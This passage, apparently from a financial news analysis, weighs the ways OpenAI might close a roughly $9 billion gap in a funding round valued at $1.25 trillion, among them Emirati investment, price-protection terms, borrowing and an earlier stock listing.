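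OpenAI was still trying to fill the round by working with investment banks to sell shares to wealthy individuals and small investors, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网. These buyers would invest at the same $1.25 trillion valuation as everyone else. OpenAI raised more than $3 billion this way in March. Raising the same amount again would cover a third of the gap, but the adviser's remark suggests this would be harder now.

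The Emirati funds could make a much bigger difference. They had discussed investing up to $10 billion, and if none of that was in the first close, they could fill the round by themselves. Dina writes that the deal would also give OpenAI an option to lease more computing capacity in the region. Negotiating that option takes longer than agreeing on a share price, so some of the missing money may have been late for reasons unrelated to demand. This is a guess, but of the explanations that fit the reports, it is the most favorable to OpenAI.

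OpenAI could also stop at $11 billion or a little more. The target had become "up to" $20 billion, so the company could call a smaller round complete. None of the reports describes a plan to do this. OpenAI had enough cash from earlier rounds to get through the winter, so stopping wouldn't cause an immediate crisis. But it would need more money sooner, and the next investors would want to know why the last ones had held back.

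In early December OpenAI was still seeking a $1.25 trillion valuation, and there were no reports of a further price cut. It could keep that valuation but offer investors better terms, such as a promise of extra shares if the company lists below the price they paid. If an investor put in $1 billion and OpenAI listed at a share price 20 percent lower, the investor's shares would be worth $800 million. OpenAI would have to give the investor 25 percent more shares to restore the $1 billion, which would reduce the other shareholders' percentage ownership. This would in effect be a price cut that applies only if the listing goes badly. Given what the two investors said about the listing price, a cautious buyer would probably ask for it.

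Borrowing would avoid the argument over the share price, but OpenAI has no credit rating, which makes loans expensive. Borrowing conditions were also getting worse. The Wall Street Journal article that reported OpenAI had less than half of its $30 billion was about a shortage of cheap money for building AI infrastructure. A loan could cover $9 billion for a while, but OpenAI would owe interest from the start, while still losing more than $9 billion every quarter.

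Listing sooner would bring in the most cash. OpenAI would raise money by selling its own shares and, unless the terms have since changed, would also get the $35 billion that Bloomberg reported Amazon had made conditional on a listing. That $35 billion is almost four times the missing $9 billion. OpenAI had already filed its draft listing documents in June.

However, the reports point to a listing in the first half of 2027. An earlier listing could also leave the investors who had just paid with a quick loss. OpenAI could still benefit, because Amazon's payment depends on OpenAI going public and, as far as Bloomberg's report shows, not on the price.
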